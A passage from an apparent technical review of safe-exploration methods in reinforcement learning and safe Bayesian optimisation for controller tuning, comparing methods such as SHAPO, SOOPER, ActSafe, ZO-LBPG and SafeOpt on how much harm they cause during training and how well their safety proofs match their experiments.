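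The same method on nearly the same task can overshoot the cost limit by different amounts in different software. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a Lagrangian version of PPO for 2 million steps each in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The robot reached a reward of about 3,000 in both, after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Costs oscillated around the limit in both, but overshot it less in CRAX. The physics engines, network sizes and handling of actions all differed, so the smaller overshoot can't be attributed to any one of them.

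Another experiment ignored safety at first. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a cost limit on the hardest level for half of the training steps, then used the result as the starting point for a constrained method in the other half. On Walker Pathway, this led to better final policies than constrained training from scratch, which had used little of the permitted cost. On Reacher Reach, all methods except FOCOPS ended above the limit. The comparison covers final performance and leaves out the cost incurred during the unconstrained half, which would count toward the total on a real machine.

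### SHAPO: lower training cost for the same reward

Mani and colleagues compare methods by plotting return, the total reward per episode, against cost during training. A method is on the frontier if no other has both a higher return and a lower cost. Changing the initial weight of a Lagrangian method usually raises both return and cost or lowers both. SHAPO (sharpness-aware policy optimisation) is meant to improve the frontier, with less cost for the same return or more return for the same cost.

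SHAPO modifies the update step of an existing method:

1. It calculates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to improve the objective.
2. It takes a small trial step the opposite way, to a nearby policy that should perform worse. A setting $\delta$ limits how different this policy can be.
3. It recalculates the direction of improvement there.
4. It returns to the original policy and updates it in the new direction.

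The worse policy gives more probability to harmful actions that the original policy rarely takes, so those actions have more influence on the update. Mani and colleagues derive formulas for this effect when the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With $\delta=0.005$, the formulas imply that a bad action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence than in an ordinary update, and an equally rare good action has about 24% less. For actions one standard deviation from the mean, the change is about 1%. With $\delta=0.0001$, the value that most often worked best in their experiments, a bad action three standard deviations from the mean has about 4% more influence and a good one about 4% less.

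The SHAPO experiments combined SHAPO with several existing methods, including CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method, and averaged each result over five seeds. Two tasks came from Safety Gym: PointGoal1, where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and PointButton1, where it has to press buttons in the right order. Training on these tasks lasted 10 million steps with a limit of $b=10$, and harm was measured by the cost rate. In the other two tasks, a simulated four-legged robot and a two-legged one had to run without falling. Each fall counted as a violation, and training lasted 5 million steps.

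In all four tasks, SHAPO improved return, training cost or both. On PointGoal1, SauteRL, which adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations, had the lowest cost rate, and SHAPO reduced that rate further without reducing SauteRL's return. For the PID-Lagrangian method, SHAPO improved the trade-off at every initial weight that Mani and colleagues tried, which suggests that it does more than make the learner more cautious. They present these results in plots rather than tables.

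The comparison may favour SHAPO somewhat because Mani and colleagues searched for good values of its two additional settings while keeping the original methods' settings as earlier researchers had tuned them. The training cost does not include this extra search. SHAPO also increases the computing time of a typical run from 85 to 100 minutes, although on a real robot the extra 15 minutes might matter less than avoiding a few falls.

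In the running tasks, the threshold is effectively zero, so total cost and cumulative violation are the same, and a safe policy would have no chance of falling. SHAPO reduced the total number of falls but did not reach a safe policy by this definition. On the two-legged robot, the 95th percentile of falls per episode stayed near one, so roughly 5% or more of episodes still ended in a fall.

SHAPO is also least cautious at the start. Mani and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the trial step amounts to planning for a pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance. With $\delta=0.0001$, the estimate is at the 33rd percentile after 1,000 independent samples and at about the 8th after 10,000. They consider this an advantage, because strong caution early on could prevent the agent from exploring. But it also means the method's protection is weakest early in training, when the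 agent knows least about what is dangerous.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

All the measures so far add up costs, so they treat 20 scattered unsafe steps the same as 20 in a row. But a motor that can cool down between brief overloads may survive the scattered steps and burn out during the continuous run. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) distinguishes these cases. It is the length of the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes.

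Two results for unconstrained PPO in CRAX show how much total cost and EMCC can differ. Its final policy has an average cost per episode of 100.4 on the easiest version of Point Goal and 99.4 on the hardest version of Point Circle. In the example episodes that Tomilin and colleagues show, the Point Goal agent cuts through hazards on its way between goals, so its unsafe steps come in separate stretches, while the Point Circle agent stays outside the arena for the whole episode. EMCC would therefore be far higher for Point Circle, even though the total costs are almost equal.

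EMCC can also reverse a ranking based on total cost. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1. One policy has 24 unsafe steps per episode in 12 separate pairs, and another has 18 in a single run. The second policy has the lower total cost (18 against 24), but the first has the lower EMCC (2 against 18). Both are safe under $b=25$ and have no cumulative violation, so a comparison that reported only violations would not distinguish them.

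EMCC does not account for how severe each unsafe step is or how many runs of unsafe steps an episode contains. A single safe step also resets the count, so two runs of 10 unsafe steps separated by one safe step score 10 instead of 20, although a motor would hardly cool down in that time.

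## Experiments that set guaranteed methods against others

Bura and colleagues' simulations of DOPE compared a guaranteed method with other methods on tasks with only a few states. Six studies published between 2024 and 2026 make similar comparisons on a wider range of problems, including grid maps, simulated robots, a remote-controlled car and a language model. Four present a method with a proof that training stays safe, and a fifth has a proof about the chance that the learned policy reaches an unsafe state. The sixth has no proof, but it uses the same kind of safety switch as one of the guaranteed methods.

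### Returning to a known safe policy

S-OPS tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to run its baseline or a new policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduce SOOPER, which can change from one to the other in the middle of an episode. Its baseline is a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or from recorded data. Each step works as follows:

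1. The new policy proposes an action.
2. The learner adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if it takes this action and then follows the baseline to the end.
3. If the sum is below the threshold $b$, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action.

Suppose $b=25$ and the episode has cost 10 so far. An action passes the check if the estimate of the remaining cost is 12 and fails if it is 16. Switching to the baseline after a failed check isn't too late, because the previous check already allowed for the cost of following the baseline from this point.

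Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume that the baseline is safe in every model the learner considers plausible, that the true dynamics are always among these models, and that the dynamics are smooth enough to learn from limited data.

The learner trains its new policy inside its own model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would go on to earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only where it can do better than the baseline.

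In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained a baseline policy in a simulator with deliberately wrong dynamics, then continued training from it under the correct dynamics. They used five simulated tasks and five random seeds. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also intervenes when an action looks unsafe, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which have no guarantees during training. All four methods started from the same baseline policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task. On tasks where another method also did so, SOOPER's final reward was about as high or higher.

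These results give the highest cost recorded for each method at any time during training. This shows whether a method broke the limit but not how often. A learner that exceeds the limit by 5 once gets the same score as one that exceeds it by 5 in every episode.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and training started from a baseline policy learned in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the baseline. Because the comparison is with the baseline policy, it shows that SOOPER can improve safely on a real machine but not that it does so faster than another method.

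Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use a similar switch but don't claim a proof. Their learner has to reach any position it is given. The two environments are CartPole, where a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole, and a simulated room where a drone flies to given points. Leaving the permitted area or tilting too far counts as a mistake and ends the episode.

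One method starts with a safety policy trained only to return to a stable state. While the learner explores, a neural network estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to get there, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes. In CartPole, the safety policy takes over when the estimate rises above 70 steps and returns control to the learner when it falls below 30.

The comparison was with a standard learner that took no account of safety. In CartPole, the standard learner reached about 98% of its goals, compared with 70% for the learner with the safety policy, partly because the safety policy stops the cart from reaching goals close to the ends of the track. The safer learner made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and none in some runs, far fewer than the standard learner. With the drone, the safer learner made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps and reached almost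 as many goals as the standard learner, though its results varied more between runs.

The switching thresholds control the trade-off between avoiding mistakes and reaching goals. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both CartPole thresholds to 30 steps, the learner made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. Setting one threshold to 70 and the other to 30 gave the best compromise. The drone, by contrast, made the fewest mistakes when the two thresholds were equal, so these settings don't carry over from one machine to another.

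The number of mistakes also depended heavily on the safety policy. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for CartPole and used each in three runs. One led to no mistakes in any run, while the worst led to more than 25. With the chosen thresholds, every CartPole mistake happened while the safety policy was in control. SOOPER's proof assumes a reliable fallback policy, and these runs show how much can depend on that assumption.

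### Widening what counts as safe

A learner can also avoid the need for a switch by running only policies it has already judged safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this with a learned model of the environment. Several models usually fit the data, and ActSafe counts a policy as safe only if its cost is at most $b$ in all of them. For example, with $b=25$, a policy whose predicted cost ranges from 15 to 32 fails, but it passes if more data narrow the range to between 17 and 24.

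ActSafe's first phase ignores reward. In each episode, the learner runs the safe policy with the most uncertain outcome, because this narrows the range of plausible models fastest and lets more policies pass the safety check. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward within the enlarged set of safe policies.

As and colleagues prove that every episode is safe with high probability, provided that the learner starts with at least one safe policy and the dynamics are smooth. After the first phase, the learner can find a policy close to the best one that gradual expansion from the starting set can reach, though a better safe policy may exist beyond that reach. The proven bound on the length of the first phase contains a factor of $T^6$, where $T$ is the length of an episode, so doubling $T$ multiplies the bound by at least 64.

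The experiments closest to this theory used Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error bar to each prediction. On two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version of ActSafe without its caution, which trusted the model's average prediction, did incur costs, as did OPAX, which explores without a safety limit. Both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe. The two versions of ActSafe differ only in their caution, so comparing them gives fairly direct evidence that caution prevented the costs.

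For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with neural networks. An untrained network can't predict which policies are safe, so every method first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the other methods on tasks from Safety Gym. Its reward was slightly below that of LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a model but doesn't explore to widen the safe set.

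Every method had the same warm-up, which affects both of this report's measures. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the warm-up takes 200 episodes. A method that first runs a safe policy 30 episodes after the warm-up then has a time of 230 episodes if the warm-up is counted, or 30 if it is not. Any violations during the warm-up belong in the total.

As and colleagues also tested whether exploring for its own sake was worthwhile, using three new tasks in which the agent gets no reward until it succeeds. ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start, though ActSafe broke the limit once, on one of the tasks. Wendl and colleagues point out that a phase that ignores reward may waste episodes on tasks with frequent rewards. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the ordinary reward, so it learns the task while it explores.

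*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, which expands a set of safe places rather than a set of policies. It is intended for problems like steering a Mars rover, which must never enter a map cell that is too steep, so the safety limit applies to every step rather than to an expected total. The learner knows where each move leads and has a few cells known to be safe. It must learn the safety and reward of the other cells from noisy measurements.

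The learner also uses a known bound $L$ on how quickly the safety score can change with distance. If the lowest plausible score of one cell is 0.5 and $L=0.08$, a cell one unit away must score at least 0.42. The learner adds that cell to its safe set if 0.42 meets the safety threshold and the learner can get there and back through safe cells. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe cell.

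The competing method, SNO-MDP, follows much the same plan as CoLSAFE-MDP but estimates safety with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP keeps a running average for each cell and its surroundings, so the time needed to add a measurement stays constant.

On terrain data from Mars, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. Its final policy had a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP entered no unsafe cells, while SNO-MDP entered one. That single violation is weak evidence of a difference in safety, especially since neither method had any violations on a synthetic map.

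The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 cells as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. However, it describes the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. One of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

CoLSAFE-MDP saves computing time but takes more steps to explore, because its safety estimates are more cautious. It may suit a rover with a slow processor. But if each step wears down the wheels or takes a minute to drive, the extra steps could matter more than saving ten seconds of computing.

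### Keeping away from the limit

A log-barrier method raises the weight on cost as a policy approaches the limit, whereas the Lagrangian methods in the last section raise it after the policy breaks the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-barrier idea to systems that learn from people's judgments, such as language models. Its method, ZO-LBPG, maximises helpfulness while keeping one or more harmlessness scores at or above set thresholds. Each score's margin is its expected value minus its threshold, so a policy is safe when every margin is zero or more.

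With a single limit, the method maximises

$$\text{helpfulness}+\eta\,\log(\text{margin}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero. Its slope is $\eta/\text{margin}$, which acts as the weight on harmlessness. With $\eta=0.01$, the weight is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.005. The method also chooses each update so that no margin can shrink by more than half. A margin of 0.4 therefore stays at 0.2 or more after one update and at 0.1 or more after two.

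To decide how to change the policy, the learner tries many slightly different policies and asks evaluators to compare the policies' answers. These trial policies could be harmful, but the method guarantees that, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe, including the trial ones. The learner must start from a policy with a known positive margin, such as a language model that already meets the harmlessness thresholds.

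Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that learns from the same kind of feedback. The first test was a synthetic task with six states, three actions and three harmlessness limits. Both methods started from the same safe policy and ran for 2,000 updates with ten seeds. In the second test, the methods adjusted eight parameters attached to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, over 300 updates with three seeds. The language-model margins below are estimates.

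| Test | Method | Unsafe policies, one per update | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, less noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.052 |
| Synthetic, less noise | ZPGPD-HF | 66.6% | −0.118 |
| Synthetic, more noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.048 |
| Synthetic, more noise | ZPGPD-HF | 68.9% | −0.179 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.025 |
| Language model | ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 |

In the synthetic task, the primal-dual method ZPGPD-HF ended closer to the best possible reward. With the language model, ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94. Part of that advantage came from policies that broke the limit, but ZPGPD-HF's safe policies alone still averaged 2.86. A developer who could contain the unsafe policies and pick a safe one afterwards would therefore do better with ZPGPD-HF.

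Simulated evaluators gave the feedback, with 256 of them judging every answer or pair of answers in each update. With one harmlessness limit, that makes about 157 million yes-or-no judgments over 300 updates. In theory, halving the permitted shortfall in reward multiplies the leading term of the bound on the number of judgments by 256.

A different kind of barrier gives each state a danger score. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn such a score $B$ together with a policy. Their method, KBSE, relies on a classical result. If the score is never negative, starts at no more than $\eta$, is at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, then

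$$\Pr(\text{reaching an unsafe state within } T \text{ steps})\le\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $\nu=1$, $c=0.0005$ and $T=200$, the probability is at most 0.2. Over 2,000 steps, the same formula gives a bound of 1.1, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound applies to the learned policy and doesn't guarantee safety during training. During training, when the score suggests that an action would be unsafe, KBSE replaces it with the closest action that it predicts to be safe.

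Majumdar and colleagues compared KBSE with Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms on seven simulated tasks. All the methods learned from scratch. KBSE did best on the more complex robots. On a four-legged robot, its final policy had a reward of 5,820 and no cost, while the best rival had a reward of 1,404 and a cost of 50. But on a pendulum task, one of the Lagrangian methods had a higher reward than KBSE and a lower cost (4.2 compared with 7.8).

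### What the proofs cover

The proofs for SOOPER and ActSafe don't cover the neural networks used in their experiments. Both proofs need a set of models that contains the true dynamics with high probability. The neural versions train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In the neural version of ActSafe, these networks are the set of plausible models, so the worst case is the highest cost that any of them predicts.

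Disagreement can be low even when all the networks are wrong. If a car has driven only on dry roads, five networks may agree that it can brake within 20 metres and all be wrong on ice. The learner would then estimate little uncertainty on ice, where it needs to be careful. On complex tasks, As and colleagues describe their use of the method as heuristic. Wendl and colleagues say that the estimates were reliable in practice, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

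SOOPER's proof also requires a very large surcharge for uncertainty. The learner multiplies its uncertainty about the next state by

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is a bound on the cost per step (or on a constant of the model, if larger), $\gamma$ discounts later steps, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the error bars and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. For $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the multiplier is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.0001 at every step would then add about 30 to the estimated cost of an episode, enough to exceed a threshold of 25 by itself. SOOPER clearly improved on its baseline in the experiments, which suggests that they used a much smaller surcharge.

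ZO-LBPG has a similar gap, even in the synthetic task, which uses a simple table instead of a neural network. The method subtracts an allowance for error from each estimated margin. In the less noisy setting, which used 2,048 sampled runs per update, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an allowance of at least 42, while the smallest margin at the start was 0.26. The learner couldn't have certified its starting policy with this allowance, so the experiments must have used a smaller allowance. Reducing it to an eighth of the starting margin, as one step of the proof requires, would take about 3.5 billion runs per update.

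Most of that number comes from a worst-case assumption about the evaluators. If nearly all of them agree, a small error in the recorded share of votes means a large error in the underlying score, and the formula allows for this in every run. Actual errors are usually much smaller, which may be why the method stayed safe with far fewer runs. For the language model, the proof also assumes that small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the policy and that it is always possible to move back from the limits. Chen and colleagues point to simple types of policy that meet the first condition but don't show that their adjusted language model meets either one.

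KBSE corrects actions with a linear model fitted to the last few steps, and the theorem doesn't bound this model's errors. The published formula for $c$ also looks too weak, because it takes a minimum over states, while the theorem requires a value of $c$ that works in every state. This could make the safety bound too favourable.

Of the five methods with proofs, CoLSAFE-MDP has experiments that match its proof most closely, because it uses no neural network and the learner knows where each move leads. Its guarantee still depends on $L$. Murali and colleagues used $L=0.08$ for both their synthetic map and Mars, but they don't show that the slope of the Martian terrain changes this gradually, and it might not around a steep crater rim.

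Runs without violations can't easily make up for these gaps, because the theorems guarantee a low probability of failure and a few runs can't measure a low probability. A method that breaks the limit in 45% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through five runs without a violation. With three runs, as in the language-model test, a method that fails 63% of the time has the same chance. The experiments show large differences between methods, such as 0% and 66.6% unsafe policies, but they can't confirm a failure rate of 1% or 5%.

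### Who started with a safe policy

The comparisons also depend on what each method had before training. The table covers the main comparison in each study.

| Method | What it had at the start | What its rivals had |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A safe policy, kept as a fallback | The same policy, but only SAILR could fall back on it |
| ActSafe, image tasks | 200,000 steps with no penalty for harm | The same |
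| ZO-LBPG, synthetic task | A safe policy with known margins | The same policy |
| KBSE | No safe policy | No safe policy |
| CoLSAFE-MDP | A map and some safe cells | The same |
| Pretrained safety policy | A policy trained for at least 2 million simulated steps | Nothing |

Only Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues gave their own method a safety policy without giving the competing method anything comparable. They trained the safety policy for 2 million steps on CartPole, four times as long as the exploration that followed, and for 2.5 million steps on the drone, two and a half times as long. Any mistakes during this training happened in a simulator and aren't included in the totals. The training also used the same simulated environments as the main test, so the safety policy didn't have to cope with different dynamics. SOOPER's baselines did, because Wendl and colleagues deliberately changed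 the dynamics.

In the SOOPER experiments, CRPO and the primal-dual method began as copies of the safe policy, and their first few updates could make them unsafe. SOOPER had the same safe policy but could return to it at any time. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of keeping a safe policy available, and any method might gain part of that benefit by adding a similar way to switch back.

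Wendl and colleagues also trained a baseline from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task and gave it to every method. SOOPER earned the most reward and stayed within the limit. The reported training costs don't include the cost of collecting the recorded steps.

### Timing and harm together

None of these six studies reports both the time to a first safe policy and the total cost of exploration for all the methods it compares. For methods that start with a safe policy, the useful figure is how long they take to find one that also earns good reward. Wendl et al. and Chen et al. plot reward and safety over training, so readers can estimate this time from the curves, but neither paper reports it as a number.

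In the less noisy synthetic task, about 1,332 of ZPGPD-HF's 2,000 updates produced an unsafe policy, and the largest excess over any one limit was 0.118. If we count one policy per update, these figures show only that the cumulative violation of that limit was at most about 157. They also don't show when the unsafe policies occurred. Since ZPGPD-HF kept crossing the limit, it probably didn't settle on safe policies until late in training, if at all.

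Majumdar and colleagues come closest to reporting both quantities. For KBSE, they give the number of safety violations during training and the point by which 90% of them had occurred. If violations were spread evenly, that point would come 90% of the way through training. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the average violation rate before and after the 90% point.

| Task | Violations in training | 90% had occurred by | Rate afterwards was lower by a factor of |
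|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 81.6% of training | 2 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82.1% | 2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7.1% | about 120 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 68.7% | 4 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27.3% | 24 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 52.6% | 8 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 20.6% | 35 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations become much less frequent later in training. This holds for the walker, humanoid and inverted pendulum tasks, but the rate only halved on the pendulum and mountain-car tasks. The ant, a four-legged robot, still had about 10,500 violations after its 90% point, more than any other task had in total. Its final policy had no cost in testing, so most of the harm happened during training.

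The 90% point depends on a method's own total, so it doesn't measure the time to a first safe policy. A learner that causes a lot of harm early can reach its 90% point early and still cause more harm afterwards than a learner that reaches it late. Majumdar and colleagues also give these figures only for KBSE, so they can't be used to compare how soon each method became safe. They argue that the measure doesn't apply to the rivals, whose definition of the task doesn't allow a set probability of violation. But the rivals trained on the same tasks with the same unsafe states, so counting how often they entered those states would have been enough for a comparison.

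## Tuning controllers on physical machines

In the CRAX benchmark, each simulated agent trained for 500 million steps. Training on that scale is impractical on a real machine, because a single trial may take seconds or minutes and one bad trial can break the machine. Wendl and colleagues trained a neural network on a real race car, but engineers often keep a standard controller and tune only two to four numbers, called gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to errors. In a drone, for example, one gain may set how hard it accelerates towards its target and another how much it damps its speed. Badly chosen gains may make the drone lag behind its target, oscillate or crash.

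In the terms used so far, a choice of gains is a policy and a trial is an episode. Time is the number of trials, and harm is usually the number of failures, meaning trials that break a limit on a quantity such as overshoot or temperature.

### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good setting in few trials. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and error bars for untried settings to choose the next trial.

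A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the setting would beat the best result so far, counting zero if it turns out worse. Constrained Bayesian optimisation fits a second model to the safety measurements and multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the setting meets the limit:

$$\text{score}(x)=\Pr\big(g(x)\le b\big)\times\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ f_{\text{best}}-f(x)\}\big].$$

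Here $f$ is the quantity to minimise, $f_{\text{best}}$ is its lowest value among settings that met the limit, $g$ is the safety measurement without noise, and $b$ is the limit.

Suppose an engineer is tuning a cooling unit to use less power without exceeding a temperature limit. Setting X has an expected improvement of 10 watts and a predicted temperature exactly at the limit. Setting Y has an expected improvement of 4 watts and a predicted temperature 3 degrees below the limit. Both temperature predictions have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The method scores each setting by multiplying its expected improvement by its probability of meeting the limit. X has a 50% chance of meeting the limit, so its score is 5. Y almost certainly meets it, so its score is about 4. The method therefore tries X, even though X has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

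*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes constrained optimisation as explicitly allowing violations during the search. Allowing them makes sense if the aim is to find the best setting that meets the limit and failures along the way have minor consequences. The review places methods that permit only a limited number of violations between constrained and safe optimisation.

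### SafeOpt: testing only what looks safe

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for machines that can't afford such failures. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety limits that are separate from performance. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe, for the same reason that the proofs about zero violation need a baseline policy. It then repeats four steps:

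1. It finds all settings whose safety measurement meets every limit even at the unfavourable end of the error bar.
2. Among these, it keeps the settings that might perform best and those that might allow it to certify further settings as safe.
3. It tests whichever of the remaining settings has the most uncertain result.
4. It updates its models with the new measurements.

With error bars of two standard deviations, SafeOpt would not test setting X, because the temperature could be 2 degrees over the limit. It could test setting Y, which would stay at least 1 degree below the limit.

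In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways. The search range included gains that would certainly cause a crash. In 30 trials, SafeOpt improved the controller and never tested an unsafe setting. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed much worse than the starting controller, so the limit was on performance and not directly on crashes.

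Defining safety by performance failed when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller. This time they measured performance by the drone's average distance from the target position. Aggressive gains kept that distance small but amplified measurement noise, and a serious crash ended the experiment. After they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous gains. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the limits that the engineer specifies, and the distance limit did not exclude the gains that led to the crash.

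Results from safe trials can also help with harder tasks. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the drone to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, then included speed in the model and used the earlier results to choose gains for faster circles. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second within its safety limits.

### How the guarantee depends on the model

SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds with high probability if the model's error bars are right. The error bars depend largely on the length scale, which determines how far apart two choices of gains must be before their results are nearly unrelated. If the length scale is too long, the model is too confident about untried gains.

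The model's length scale affects how far SafeOpt may move from a setting it has already tested. Suppose the model starts with a predicted safety margin of 0 everywhere and a standard deviation of 1, and the starting setting then has a measured margin of 1, with almost no noise. With the kind of Gaussian process that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, and error bars of two standard deviations, SafeOpt may test settings up to about 0.32 length scales away. That distance is 0.016 for a length scale of 0.05, which they chose for the drone's gains, and 0.063 for a length scale of 0.2. If settings become unsafe at a distance of 0.03, the next trial is safe with the shorter length scale but might not be with the longer one.

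Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length scale before the experiments instead of estimating it from the results. SafeOpt chooses its own data, and fitting the model to such data can make the error bars unreliable. Fixing the length scale avoids this problem but requires some prior knowledge of the machine.

The experiments also used narrower error bars than the theory may require. A width of two standard deviations roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but not over the whole search. A setting that barely passes the safety check has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 trials had used such settings and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would have been about 50%. Many of the trials were well inside the safe region, so the real chance was presumably much lower.

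The theoretical limit on the length of the search is also far above the 30 trials the drone needed. For 1,000 settings that SafeOpt could reach safely, measurement noise of 0.1 and a required accuracy of 0.1, the limit is about 174,000 trials, multiplied by two further factors that depend on the model and grow with the number of trials.

### When SafeOpt broke the limit more often

In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) tuned the controller for the drive that moves one axis of a grinding machine. The controller had a position gain and a velocity gain. The safety constraint limited overshoot, the distance by which the axis moves past its target.

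They compared constrained optimisation with two versions of SafeOpt in a simulation of the drive. Each search began with 15 measurements from a range that the simulation had shown to be safe, so the time to a first safe setting was zero. Each method then ran 50 trials. The error score combines several tracking errors, and lower is better.

| Method, in simulation | Median violations in 50 trials | Final error score (× 10⁻⁴) |
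|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | 1 | 1.50 |
| SafeOpt, model settings fitted to the first 15 measurements | 5 | 1.55 |
| SafeOpt, cautious model settings fixed in advance | 0 | 1.59 |

Constrained optimisation, which has no safety guarantee, broke the overshoot limit less often than the fitted version of SafeOpt and also found better gains. Khosravi and colleagues explain that the best gains in the simulation were far from the limit. Constrained optimisation moved towards those gains and had little need to test settings near the limit. SafeOpt also tries to enlarge its safe region, so it tested settings near the edge of that region.

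SafeOpt tests near the edge of the safe range, which shouldn't cause many violations if the error bars are right. The fitted version probably caused violations because it was overconfident. Its length scales came from 15 measurements, all in the safe range, so it had no data on how overshoot behaves beyond the limit. The cautious version used shorter length scales and a larger prior variance, which made it less certain about untried settings, and it had a median of zero violations.

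Khosravi and colleagues report that caution slowed the search. The final scores are only weak evidence of this, because the cautious version's confidence interval, 1.59 ± 0.13, includes the fitted version's score of 1.55. The table also omits the size of the violations.

### What ran on the real drive

Khosravi and colleagues never ran SafeOpt on the machine. They ran only constrained optimisation there, and they added safety measures of their own:

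- In 26 trials, they raised each gain in turn until vibration crossed a set threshold. The value at which this happened is called the critical gain.
- They limited the search to at most 75% of each critical gain and added a penalty for settings close to it.
- They took 15 measurements to fit the model, and the optimiser then stopped after five more trials.

The whole procedure took 46 trials, including five by the optimiser. It halved the initial overshoot and improved overall performance by more than 20% compared with the standard gains. Each of the two scans ran until vibration crossed the safety threshold, so the procedure deliberately broke that threshold at least twice to find out where it was. Khosravi and colleagues don't report how many trials on the drive exceeded the overshoot limit.

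In the simulation, the best position gain was 45.5 and the best velocity gain 5.9, both well away from the limit, so constrained optimisation had few violations. On the real drive, the best gains without the penalty were 27.75 and 1.43, at the edge of the range that the scans had cleared as safe. Constrained optimisation would have moved towards that edge, so without the scans it might have broken the limit more often than it did in the simulation.

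Relay feedback tuning, a conventional technique, is much faster because it calculates all the gains from a single test, but it gives worse performance. In another simulated comparison, constrained optimisation needed 25 initial measurements and about 71 further trials, but relay tuning's error score was nearly twice that of constrained optimisation.

### A budget for failures

Many machines can survive small, brief constraint violations but not large ones. Violation-aware Bayesian optimisation (*VABO*; Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) lets the engineer decide in advance how much violation to allow. Like SafeOpt, it starts from at least one setting known to be safe.

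Each violation uses up part of a budget $B$. In the experiments, a trial that exceeded the temperature limit by $s$ degrees used up $s^2$. A budget of 10 therefore covers ten violations of 1 degree or one of about 3.2 degrees. Over 20 trials, the violations can add up to at most about 14 degrees, which happens when every trial exceeds the limit by about 0.7 degrees.

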